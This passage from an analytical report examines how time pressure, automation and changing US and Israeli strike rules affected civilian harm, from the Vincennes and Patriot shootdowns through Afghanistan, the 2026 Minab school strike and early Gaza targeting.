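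Concern for American soldiers explains only part of this. In another version, respondents could also choose a deal that ended the war by letting Iran's supreme leader keep a purely spiritual role and escape prosecution. Preble (2017) reports in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* that 41.1 per cent chose the deal and 40.3 per cent still chose the nuclear strike. Some respondents' written explanations were openly vengeful. A wish for revenge may also weaken limits in a real war, but it has little to do with time pressure.

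*The Stopping Power of Norms* (Carpenter and Montgomery, 2020) repeated the main question and let people answer in their own words. According to UMass Amherst, most rejected both options and proposed negotiation, withdrawal or attacks on military targets. More than 80 per cent agreed that civilians should never be the object of attack. People asked to think about law and ethics beforehand were much less likely to approve of bombing the city.

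Conversely, answering questions about war crimes can weaken people's grasp of the law, according to *Breaking Bad?* (Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen, 2020). Respondents who had just considered the Iranian scenario were much more likely to say that bombing civilians was legal than those who answered the legal question first.

These results conflict less than the dispute suggests. Respondents give up nothing by agreeing that civilians should never be targets, and many who believe it may still give way in a scenario where sparing civilians means 20,000 American deaths. Open-ended answers let people avoid that dilemma, so they are a weak test of whether the belief would hold. However, real leaders usually have more than two choices if somebody has time to work them out. Haste may therefore weaken limits by leaving fewer options, as when British ministers in May 1940 turned to the bombing plan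 that was already prepared.

The respondents in both studies bore no responsibility, and the researchers told them what each option would achieve, which no leader knows for certain. People who favour a strike because it will end the war are relying on the kind of prediction that often proved wrong in the bombing campaigns against Germany.

### Troops in Iraq

Soldiers can report what they have done, although they may not do so honestly. In the late summer of 2006 an Army research group, the Mental Health Advisory Team, surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines anonymously in Iraq and, for the first time, asked about ethics. According to JURIST's *Pentagon troop survey finds abusing Iraqi non-combatants broadly accepted* (2007), 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the Marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect. More than a third thought that torture should be allowed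 to save a comrade's life, and fewer than half said they would report a team member for unethical behaviour.

About 10 per cent of the soldiers surveyed said they had mistreated a non-combatant or damaged property unnecessarily. This is probably an undercount. Units' own mental health staff handed out the questionnaires, as Cooper, Newton and Yarvis explain in *Provision of Mental Health Services in Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07*, so soldiers might not have trusted the promise of anonymity. The figure also covers conduct ranging from breaking a door to beating someone.

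An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said that the troops who had such thoughts "did not act on them". This claim is hard to reconcile with the tenth who admitted doing something wrong.

Misconduct was more common among troops under more stress. Soldiers who screened positive for a mental health problem were twice as likely to have hit or kicked a non-combatant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*. High anger and heavy combat were linked to mistreatment at about the same rate. The survey also linked longer deployments to worse morale. Yet a month before releasing these results, the Pentagon had extended Army tours from 12 months to as many as 15 to provide troops for a plan to reverse the course of the war (*U.S. Marines unlikely to report civilian abuse* (2007)).

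In a later study, published in The Lancet in 2011, the Army psychiatrist Christopher Warner and colleagues surveyed an infantry brigade in Iraq and found that the frequency and intensity of combat predicted misconduct best. Once they adjusted for combat, post-traumatic stress disorder no longer predicted it. Heavy fighting may therefore have caused both the illness and the abuse. This weakens the last step in the argument that campaign pressure lengthened tours, long tours damaged soldiers' minds, and damaged soldiers abused civilians.

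Warner's team mainly wanted to know whether training could help. Between December 2007 and January 2008, seven to eight months into a 15-month tour, the brigade's leaders showed their soldiers film clips and discussed the clips with them. The researchers compared 397 soldiers surveyed before the training with 421 surveyed three months after it.

- Soldiers who reported damaging or destroying private property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent.
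- Soldiers willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent.

These are large changes for a few hours of training, and the soldiers were still at war when they reported them. But every soldier in the brigade was due to receive the training, so the researchers had no untrained group for comparison. Violence in Iraq was falling during those months, which would have reduced misconduct even without the training. Soldiers who had recently heard their own officers condemn abuse also had a new reason not to admit it. The training probably did some good, but the study can't show how much.

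Other trainers have tried to teach ethics under strain. *Battlefield ethics training* discusses putting morally ambiguous situations into demanding field exercises, so that soldiers practise handling them while tired and under pressure. This seems closer to wartime conditions than a classroom discussion, but the resemblance does not show that the training changes conduct in war.

### The Vincennes

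On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Two missiles hit it about seven minutes later. Captain Will Rogers had roughly three minutes and forty seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

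Vincennes carried Aegis, then the Navy's most advanced radar and computer system. Because its recordings survived, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) could compare what the equipment displayed with what the crew reported. Several of the crew's errors made the airliner seem hostile.

- Identity: an operator briefly picked up a military identification code, probably from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and the crew attached it to the airliner. They reported an F-14 fighter.
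- Schedule: a sailor looked for the flight in the airline timetable and missed it. The control room was dark, the timetable used another time zone and the flight was late, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*.
- Altitude: crew members told Rogers that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, when the ship's own data showed it climbing.

Meanwhile one of the ship's guns jammed, and Rogers turned so sharply to aim another that loose objects flew across the control room. The investigators described the crew's thinking as "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once they expected an attack, they fitted the data to it. A few miles away, Commander David Carlson of the frigate Sides was tracking the same aircraft and judged it no threat.

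Rogers told his superior that he would shoot if the aircraft came within 20 miles, and the superior agreed but ordered him to warn it. The crew broadcast repeated warnings, which the airliner never answered, and Rogers held fire until it was about ten miles away. Two officers had considered the decision, as good procedure requires, but the superior knew only what Rogers had told him, so he could not correct a mistake about the aircraft's identity or height.

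Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as a case of a crew rejecting correct output from a computer, which doesn't fit the usual fear that people trust machines too much. "Rejecting" may be too strong, since the sailors seem to have misread the displays rather than overruled them. Their errors also spread beyond the ship. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside the civilian air corridor. The inquiry contradicted him on each point, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

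### Patriot in 2003

The opposite error occurred during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot battery, which fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles, shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew of two. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The Army Research Laboratory calculated that attacks on friendly aircraft made up 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements, which implies about eleven engagements.

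The software had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and the aircraft gave no friendly identification signal. The crew had about a minute to decide. British investigators concluded that the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

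A person approved the launch at the Tornado, so the battery met any requirement for a human in the loop. But the crew had little basis for contradicting the computer. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army had spent 12 years training Patriot officers mainly to defeat ballistic missiles, and some of the skills needed to follow ordinary air traffic had atrophied. This loss of skill resembles practical drift.

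It is doubtful that anyone even approved the second shootdown. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that officers had ordered the launchers to readiness as a precaution while the system was in automatic mode, and it fired.

Patriot's designers had a good reason to automate it, because a ballistic missile arrives so fast that everyone in the camp below may die while a human carefully checks the target. The trouble came from applying the same habits to aircraft, where a few more seconds would have helped. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that the Army Research Laboratory's team blamed "undisciplined automation" and recommended more effective operator control and more expert crews. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* recounts that the Pentagon's Defense Science Board called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and wrote that it could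 not understand why nobody had properly fixed it.

In the Tornado case, engineers and trainers had made most of the judgments long before the war, when they decided what the software would treat as a missile and how crews should respond. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than is warranted, the organisation is at fault even if no operator is biased. Counting the seconds that officers spend on an approval, as journalists did in Gaza, is therefore only part of the test, because an officer with ten minutes and no independent information is in much the same position as one with ten seconds.

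### Which effects are well supported

The link between heavy combat and mistreatment of civilians has the firmest support. It appeared in the 2006 survey and again in Warner's brigade, and it is consistent with Morrow's finding that compliance was worse in bloodier wars. However, all of this evidence is correlational, and both surveys covered only American troops in Iraq.

Repeated experiments show that some people abandon a correct answer when a machine advises a different one. The rate varies too much with the task and the participants for anyone to apply it to a command post. Surveys consistently show that public support for sparing civilians depends heavily on the options and reminders respondents receive, though researchers disagree about which version of the questions comes closest to a real war.

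Three more specific findings each rest on one study: that cadets resist bad advice better than civilians their age, that a reminder of the law sharply reduces support for bombing a city, and that ethics training during a deployment reduces misconduct. The last finding would matter most to an army, and a trial that trained some battalions a few months before others could test it.

The evidence that lack of time itself makes officers approve bad strikes is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. In both the Vincennes and Tornado cases, crews lacked reliable information and relevant training as well as time, and there were no inquiries into crews who faced similar deadlines without killing anyone. The military experiments changed the deadline and the difficulty together. A direct test would give the same officers comparable targets, with one minute to decide on some and ten minutes on others,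 and record how often they refused to approve a strike.

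## What happened when the United States tightened and loosened its rules on civilian harm

The American record since 2008 is the closest thing to a field test of strict and loose rules. The United States changed its rules on air strikes several times, sometimes tightening them and sometimes loosening them, while the United Nations and private monitors counted the dead. The comparison is rough because the enemy, the number of troops and the number of bombs also changed.

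### Afghanistan under tighter rules

In August 2008 an American air strike on the Afghan village of Azizabad killed about 90 civilians by the UN's count. General David McKiernan, the American who led the NATO force, responded in September with a tactical directive that ordered troops to reduce harm to civilians when using force. The following May, American bombs hit the village of Granai. The Afghan government counted 140 dead civilians, and the American military counted at least 26.

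General Stanley McChrystal took command in June 2009 and issued a much stricter directive in July. Troops could use bombs or artillery against homes only under a few conditions, which he kept secret. They could still call for either in self-defence if they had no other option. He justified the order with what he called "insurgent math", which ProPublica explains as the idea that every innocent person killed creates at least ten new enemies.

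His successor, General David Petraeus, kept the limits in August 2010 but forbade lower commanders to add their own restrictions without his approval. In June 2012, after a strike in Logar province killed 18 civilians, General John Allen barred air strikes on homes except as a last resort in self-defence.

The table compares the UN's yearly counts of civilians killed from the air with the number of weapons the US Air Force recorded releasing. The last two rows include only deaths from American and allied strikes, because by then Afghanistan had its own bombers.

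| Year | Change in the rules | Weapons released | Civilians killed | Deaths per 100 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | McKiernan's directive, September | 5,100 | 552 | 11 |
| 2009 | McChrystal's directive, July | 4,200 | 359 | 9 |
| 2010 | Petraeus's revision, August | 5,100 | 171 | 3 |
| 2011 | None of note | 5,400 | 187 | 3 |
| 2012 | Allen's limit on striking homes, June | 4,100 | 126 | 3 |
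| 2016 | Last full year before the loosening | 1,300 | 127 | 10 |
| 2019 | Two years after the loosening | 7,400 | about 550 | 7 |

Aircraft released as many weapons in 2010 as in 2008 and killed fewer than a third as many civilians. The Air Force's weapons count leaves out Army helicopters, which also killed civilians, so the rates are approximate, but that omission is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Other changes contributed, including a greater reliance on night raids, which moved some of the killing from the air to the ground. However, the total number of civilian deaths the UN attributed to foreign and Afghan government forces also fell, from 828 in 2008 to 440 in 2010.

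In December 2009, President Obama announced that troops would start to leave in July 2011, which gave commanders about eighteen months to show results. The limit held despite this time pressure, most likely because McChrystal thought sparing civilians was the way to win. That explanation fits Legro's argument about military culture.

### Whether restraint cost American lives

American deaths in Afghanistan rose from 155 in 2008 to about 500 in 2010, and many soldiers, bereaved families and members of Congress blamed the rules. The critics' best-known example is the ambush at Ganjgal on 8 September 2009, when insurgents trapped a column of Afghan soldiers and their American trainers. The trapped men called repeatedly for artillery, but officers at a nearby command post refused much of it, citing the danger to villagers, and five Americans died.

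An Army inquiry blamed negligent leadership at the command post. McChrystal's order allowed artillery for troops in that position, so the officers appear to have applied a stricter rule than the one he wrote. Petraeus's ban on extra restrictions addressed this problem. McChrystal's order may still have contributed, because an order that makes officers afraid of killing civilians will sometimes make them refuse artillery when they should approve it.

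Total troop deaths give the critics less support. The number of American troops roughly tripled between 2008 and 2010, from about 32,000 to about 100,000, so the death rate changed much less than the number of deaths. Many of the added troops went to Helmand and Kandahar, the most dangerous provinces. Roadside bombs caused more than half of the combat deaths, and looser rules for pilots could have done little to prevent those. Larry Lewis, an analyst who studied civilian casualties for the military, concluded in 2013 that the force had reduced them without any apparent rise in its own losses. He worked partly from classified data, which outsiders can't check. The rules probably did lead to more troop deaths in some fights, but nobody has shown that they raised the total.

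### Attacks that followed civilian deaths

McChrystal's figure of ten new enemies was a rule of thumb. In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2010), Luke Condra, Joseph Felter, Radha Iyengar and Jacob Shapiro tried to measure the real effect, using the military's records of civilian casualties and insurgent attacks. They matched districts with similar trends in violence, then compared what happened after foreign forces killed or injured civilians in one district but not the other.

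A typical incident, with two civilian casualties, led to about six extra attacks in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. Deaths elsewhere in the country made no difference, which suggests that revenge, rather than propaganda, motivated the attacks. The team found no such effect in Iraq. But in a 2012 paper using data for 2004 to 2009, Condra and Shapiro found that killings of civilians there by the American-led coalition predicted more insurgent violence, and killings by insurgents predicted less.

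Matching can't rule out every other explanation. For example, a planned offensive in a district would both kill civilians and draw attacks, whatever the residents felt. Still, this is the best evidence that limiting civilian harm can protect an army's own soldiers. The effect depends on having soldiers whom the bereaved and their neighbours can attack. An air force that bombs a distant country has no patrols there to protect, so it lacks this practical reason for restraint.

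### The loosening of 2017

By 2017 the American aim in Afghanistan had changed from winning over villagers to forcing the Taliban to negotiate. In August President Trump announced wider authority to attack. In October Defense Secretary James Mattis told Congress that he had dropped the requirement that the enemy be near Afghan or American-advised troops before aircraft could strike.

Neta Crawford of Brown University's Costs of War project calculated in 2020 that civilian deaths from American and allied strikes in Afghanistan rose by about 330 per cent between 2016 and 2019. Weapons released rose more than fivefold, so civilian deaths per weapon did not increase. One battle in Kunduz province, in which American aircraft killed 33 civilians, inflated the 2016 rate. Excluding that battle, the rate was about 7 deaths per 100 weapons in both years.

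So the looser rules led to more deaths by permitting more strikes, but they did not measurably make the average strike more careless. Written rules alone don't explain the rate in the table, which had already doubled from its 2010–2012 level before Mattis changed anything. This may be because by 2016 most foreign ground troops had left and pilots were often supporting Afghan units fighting in towns.

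Supporters of the change can point out that the Taliban signed an agreement with the United States in February 2020, but the Taliban took Kabul eighteen months later.

### A civilian-protection programme, built and then emptied

Mattis, who loosened the Afghan rule, also started the work that led to the Pentagon's main effort to protect civilians. After strikes in Syria and Iraq killed nearly 200 people in three incidents during one week of March 2017, lawmakers pressed him to order a review. Progress was slow until August 2021, when an American missile in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine relatives, seven of them children. Lloyd Austin, by then defence secretary, approved an action plan in 2022.

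The plan created a programme called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, which about 200 people worked on. Some were assigned to the regional commands. They mapped where civilians lived and worked, checked the no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected places, and sometimes argued against a proposed strike. Others worked at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence near Washington, which trained staff and studied past mistakes. Critics said that the laws of war and the targeting process already protected civilians, and that more oversight might make commanders slow to adapt.

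Pete Hegseth shared that view when he became defence secretary in January 2025. ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) describes a poll in which he gave the heads of the major commands three choices: cut 65 per cent of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or abolish the programme. Nine chose the 65 per cent cut. The commanders responsible for nuclear weapons and cyber operations asked to keep the whole programme. The Army's civilian leadership favoured abolition, and its acting secretary called the work redundant.

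Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, wanted to keep all 16 of its specialists. Its leaders wrote that cutting them would make American strikes less efficient because of "an increased risk of target misidentification". They said the command needed at least nine.

Central Command's civilian harm team was left with one person. Admiral Brad Cooper, who now heads the command, says the team previously had ten, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). ProPublica reported in March 2026 that the command had refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign. Across the Pentagon, the programme shrank from a little under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time. The centre near Washington went from 40 staff to nine during 2025.

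Hegseth could not close the centre without the consent of Congress, which had written it into law, so it stayed open without the people to do its work. This is an almost pure example of hollowing out. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in May 2026 that civilian-protection work was largely inactive. The cuts were not a response to time pressure in a war with Iran, since Hegseth made most of them about a year before that war began.

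Software has replaced some staff work. The centre built an AI assistant that cut the time needed for a civilian assessment by 97 per cent in one Army exercise, The Intercept reported. A defence official also praised a new tool in the Maven targeting software for giving commanders a fuller picture of civilians nearby. If these tools are accurate, a smaller staff could protect civilians as well as before. But the 97 per cent figure measures only speed, and an assistant that draws on old records will give outdated answers.

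In February 2025, Hegseth dismissed the services' top lawyers, whom he described as "roadblocks". Junior lawyers stayed in the strike cells and still review targets. If the dismissals affected them, it would be by making them fear the consequences of saying no, which is hard to observe from outside.

### Yemen, and a vanishing record

The first large campaign after the cuts began was against Yemen's Houthi movement in the spring of 2025. It killed 153 civilians and wounded 243, according to the Pentagon's annual report, and most of the deaths came from two strikes. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian casualties, recorded reports of at least 224 civilian deaths. By its count, American forces killed about as many Yemeni civilians in 52 days as in the previous 23 years.

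That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the earlier operations were occasional drone strikes and raids, and a sustained bombing campaign would have killed more people under any rules. Strikes also increased elsewhere at the same time. In Somalia they rose from 21 in 2024 to at least 125 in Trump's first year back in office. Without figures for civilian deaths per weapon, like those for Afghanistan, nobody can separate the effect of missing staff from the effect of more bombing.

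The cuts have made that test harder to run. The Pentagon dropped a database for tracking civilian harm. In May 2026 Cooper said that his command had one active civilian-casualty investigation after firing 13,629 munitions at Iran, and had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. Teachers had just told families that war had begun and that they should fetch their children. After the first explosion, the principal led a group of pupils into the prayer room, where a second missile struck. Some accounts describe three missiles. The United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks.

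| Source | Dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, early March | 168 | Not separated |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156, including an unborn child | 120 pupils |
| Letter from American senators, July, citing press reports | At least 175 | About 120 |
| Airwars, October | At least 157, all named | 123 |

The lower figures are better supported. Iran's own prosecutor reduced the official toll, which a government inflating it for propaganda would be unlikely to do. Airwars (2026) found independent sources for 152 of the prosecutor's 156 names, before later inquiries raised its own minimum. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reported for CNN that Iranian state media had counted 168 children and 14 adults, but they seem to have mistaken the early total for the number of children.

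The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, in a building that had once been part of the base. Satellite pictures show that the school was fenced off from the base and given a separate entrance between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the military's main target records, still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command took their coordinates from that record, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*.

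Several people had a chance to catch the error. In a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), 25 Democratic senators cite press reports that an analyst noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst entered the remark in a system that had no link to the target database. Others reviewed the site several times afterwards without correcting the record. According to Cohen's sources, senior commanders bypassed database warnings just before the war that information on Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of those sources said the reason was "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the opening of the war.

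The haste at Minab came from the campaign, not from engagement time pressure. The school could not move, and the administration had spent weeks planning the war. But leaders wanted a very large first strike, and each doubtful target that staff stopped to check would have made it smaller. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on such old data shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. That is hard to dispute when the target was a fixed building and recent images were available.

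A limit on civilian harm would not have saved the school. Staff who believe a building is a naval facility will estimate few or no civilian deaths, so the strike will pass under almost any limit above zero. As Just Security points out, a lawyer working from the same record would also have missed the mistake. Both limits and legal reviews depend on an accurate description of the target.

### What Maven did

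In the Iran war, Palantir's Maven Smart System merged radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The system also proposed which unit should strike a target and with what weapon. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the total number of targets rose from about a thousand on the first day to 13,000 within a month.

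Whether Maven contributed to the strike on Minab is in dispute. Sources who spoke to The New York Times (2026) in March described a common human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that human reviewers would have checked the targets in the last day or two before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for software that compares new satellite images with old ones, but it is unclear whether anyone did. The Pentagon's unpublished report, however, cites "an overreliance on AI" along with flawed intelligence and old imagery, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

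Both accounts could be right. People put the building on the list and left it there, but staff who work from a tidy list on a screen may assume that an earlier step has checked it. Just Security suggests that if Maven took in the old records without a step to verify them, it made them look more reliable than they were. The Patriot crews of 2003 had a similar problem.

Striking faster also causes more mistakes, even if no single decision gets worse. Suppose one entry in a thousand on a target list is wrong and nobody catches it. A force that hits ten targets a day makes such a mistake about once in a hundred days, and a force that hits 1,000 makes about one every day. To keep the number of mistakes constant, the faster force would need a list with a hundredth of the error rate, but the Pentagon cut the staff who looked for errors.

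In *Maven's dawn*, written for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined the first American experiments with Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that the software had reduced civilian harm. Reported harm rose after Maven was introduced, but the campaign was also changing, so the software may not have caused the rise.

### An inquiry without a published result

Trump first said that Iran had hit the school. By 11 March American officials were telling reporters that a preliminary military inquiry pointed to the United States, and Hegseth promised that a general from outside Central Command would investigate. That officer submitted a report in April, according to members of Congress. The report then stayed with Central Command.

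Cohen's sources also said that nobody had ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the intelligence on a strike. They called this unprecedented for such a notable case. A US official replied that the independent inquiry had replaced that stage, and that the delay came from tracing failures that went back years. In June, senators proposed withholding much of Hegseth's travel budget until he delivered the report, WOKV reported. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in early July that the number of munitions that had hit the school was still unknown, and that Trump said he had seen nothing to make him believe the United States was responsible.

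In September a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime. The State Department said the mission's report was not credible. As of mid-October, the Pentagon planned to hold back its own report until at least after the 3 November midterm elections.

Legal liability depends partly on what warnings commanders received. Just Security argued in the spring that a war-crimes prosecution was unlikely, since nobody in the chain seemed to have known that the building was a school, and that dereliction of duty was a more realistic charge. It made an exception for commanders who had received a specific warning. The warnings described in the July reports were about the age of the data on many targets, and a court might not treat a general warning as knowledge about one building.

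### Did the cuts cause the strike?

Democratic senators suspected this within days. In March, more than 45 of them complained that the cuts had deprived commands of resources to prevent civilian harm, the Associated Press reported. Former members of the programme say its staff would have started mapping civilian sites and updating the no-strike list months earlier, when planning for Iran began. Central Command had predicted in writing that this type of error would become more likely.

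To prevent the strike, though, a fully staffed team would have had to look at this building, recognise a school and get it off the target list. A team of 16 with several months could plausibly have looked at it by comparing known Iranian schools with the targets, and recognising it was easy because public maps had marked the school for years. It is less clear that the team could have got it off the list, because the analyst who recognised the school in 2019 achieved nothing, and in 2026 commanders overrode warnings that they did have.

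The programme's history is also mixed evidence. It had people at Central Command from its early days, yet the wrong entry remained uncorrected. That may only mean that Iran was not yet a priority. A current defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed centre. If that is true, leaders' attitudes did more harm than the loss of staff, and restoring posts would not undo it. Wrong target data has also killed people without any staff cuts. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, reportedly because of an outdated map.

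However, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* states that analysts could not update all the old information before the strikes began. More staff might have updated more of it. An automatic flag is also easier to dismiss than a colleague in the room with a photograph of a playground.

On this evidence, the cuts raised the chance of such a strike, but nobody has shown that they caused this one. The error predated the cuts, which removed one of the last chances to find it.

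Pentagon chief Hegseth said in March that the United States had "attempted in every way possible to avoid civilian casualties" and accused Iran of attacking civilians indiscriminately, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. The broader case for looser rules is that a fast, overwhelming opening destroys missiles before the enemy can launch them and may shorten the war. That argument has some force for a launcher that will move within the hour, but very little for a building that had stood in the same place for over a decade.

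Speed did not end the fighting in Iran quickly either. Nine months later it continued, and the Strait of Hormuz was still effectively under blockade. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". A slower campaign might have gone worse, but there is no way to know.

The Pentagon has moved towards its commanders' original advice. In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, its policy chief, proposed to rebuild the programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35 per cent of the old number. Nine commanders had asked to keep the same share a year earlier. Every regional command could rebuild its team, and the centre would move from the Army to the Joint Staff. Colby listed the programme's tasks as investigating civilian harm, reporting to Congress and paying those harmed. All three happen after a strike, so a team with only those duties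 would have been too late to prevent the harm in Minab.

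## Israel's strike rules and AI target selection in Gaza

The American changes to strike rules came months or years apart, but Israel's army changed its rules on the first day of the Gaza war. On the morning of 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that ruled Gaza, broke into southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took roughly 250 hostages. According to reporters who later reviewed the orders, the army's leaders issued the main one at 1 p.m., while their troops were still fighting inside Israel. Over the following weeks, intelligence officers also came to depend on AI software to supply targets. The looser rules and the software arrived separately, though people often treat them as one change, and it matters which did more to endanger civilians.

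### The order of 7 October

*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) is the fullest account of the orders. Kingsley and his colleagues at The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reviewed military records and checked the orders with officers who knew them.

The army graded strikes by the number of civilians they might kill. Level Zero allowed none, Level One up to five, Level Two up to ten and Level Three up to 20. The 7 October order made Level Three the standard.

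| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Many strikes went ahead only if officers expected no civilian deaths. The limit was sometimes five and rarely ten or more |
| 7 October 2023, 1 p.m. | Mid-ranking officers could risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, on fighters of any rank |
| 8 October, 10:50 p.m. | All strikes together could endanger up to 500 civilians a day |
| 10 October | The army removed the daily cap |
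| 5 November | Officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians when striking low-ranking fighters who posed no imminent threat to troops |
| Late January 2024 | Officers needed special permission for nearly all strikes that deadly, except those on the most senior Hamas commanders |

The order also widened the set of targets. Earlier campaigns had concentrated on senior commanders, weapons stores and rocket launchers. Officers could now pursue the lowest-ranking fighters, lookouts, and money changers they suspected of handling Hamas's funds. They could bomb a junior fighter at home among relatives and neighbours, where previously they would have waited until he was alone outside. They needed a senior commander's approval only when the target was near a sensitive site such as a school or clinic, and commanders regularly gave it.

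The daily cap was the only limit on the total. At 20 civilians a strike, it allowed 25 strikes a day. Officials described it as a precaution, but Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, told the Times that officers might read it as a quota. After the army removed it, the remaining limits applied only to individual strikes, so an officer could approve any number of strikes.

A senior officer told Kingsley's team that the army's leaders changed the rules because they believed Israel faced an existential threat and feared that Hamas's allies in Lebanon would invade too. This is close to what Walzer meant by a supreme emergency, and on the afternoon of 7 October the fear was reasonable. But the fear justifies some parts of the order better than others. Bombing a rocket crew could stop an attack in progress, but bombing a low-ranking fighter in his bed did little about the gunmen already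 in Israel. More than a year later, the limits were still looser than before the war.

The army acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed but said it had followed the law throughout. The Jerusalem Post also reported that the army called the conflict "unprecedented" and said the circumstances affected its "ability to take feasible precautions". That argument relies on "feasible" being a loose term, but the army itself had chosen to hit hundreds of targets a day.

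The order also made optional the "roof knocks", small warning shots at a roof that give residents time to leave. Officers rarely used them after 7 October. The Jerusalem Post notes that international law does not require them. Omer Tishler, the air force's chief of staff, said that roof knocking was a term for "rounds" of fighting and not for war, according to *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call.

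Israel targeted Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Islamic Jihad, a militia allied with Hamas, under both versions of the rules. In August 2014 Israeli officers phoned two of his neighbours and fired a warning shot before destroying his house, and everyone escaped, including him. On 10 October 2023 an aircraft bombed his siblings' home without warning while he was visiting. His brother told the Times that the bomb killed al-Najjar and 20 members of his extended family, the youngest two months old.

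### Estimating who was inside

Officers can apply a limit of 20 civilians only if someone counts the people in the building. For the most careful counts, officers hacked the target's phone to hear who was near him and traced the phones of the building's other known residents, which could take more than an hour. Seven officials and soldiers told the Times that officers often lacked the time or resources for this, particularly when targeting junior fighters early in the war.

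The army instead used a simpler method. It divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them a few city blocks in size, and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with pre-war levels. Officers then assumed that the same share of people had left each building as had left the sector around it. If phone use in a sector had fallen to a fifth of its pre-war level, they would count a house with 16 pre-war residents as holding about three people.

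This method depends on people having electricity, a working network and no reason to crowd together, and in Gaza these conditions often failed. On 16 November 2023 the army bombed a house on the edge of Gaza City, saying it was trying to destroy a tunnel. Before the war, 16 members of the Malaka family had lived there. Two surviving brothers told the Times that 52 people were inside and at least 42 died. Because the neighbourhood was mostly empty, the formula would have produced an estimate of only a few people. An estimate of three would have been within even the old limit of five, just as a wrong record would have allowed the strike on the school at Minab under any limit above zero.

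Estimates also went out of date because hours often passed before the strike. In mid-November 2023 the air force bombed a house to kill a money changer, seven hours after officers had last checked his location. He had left, and the bomb killed two women.

American special operations officers warned their Israeli counterparts from November that the model was producing badly wrong numbers, and Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to check buildings with drones. Little changed for at least several weeks. The army also rarely counted the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike afterwards, so it could not measure how wrong its estimates were.

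### How the software found targets

In earlier wars officers drew on a "target bank", a database of people and places that analysts had already researched. In 2023 the air force used up much of it within days. At least five officers told the Times that superiors encouraged them to propose a certain number of new targets each day.

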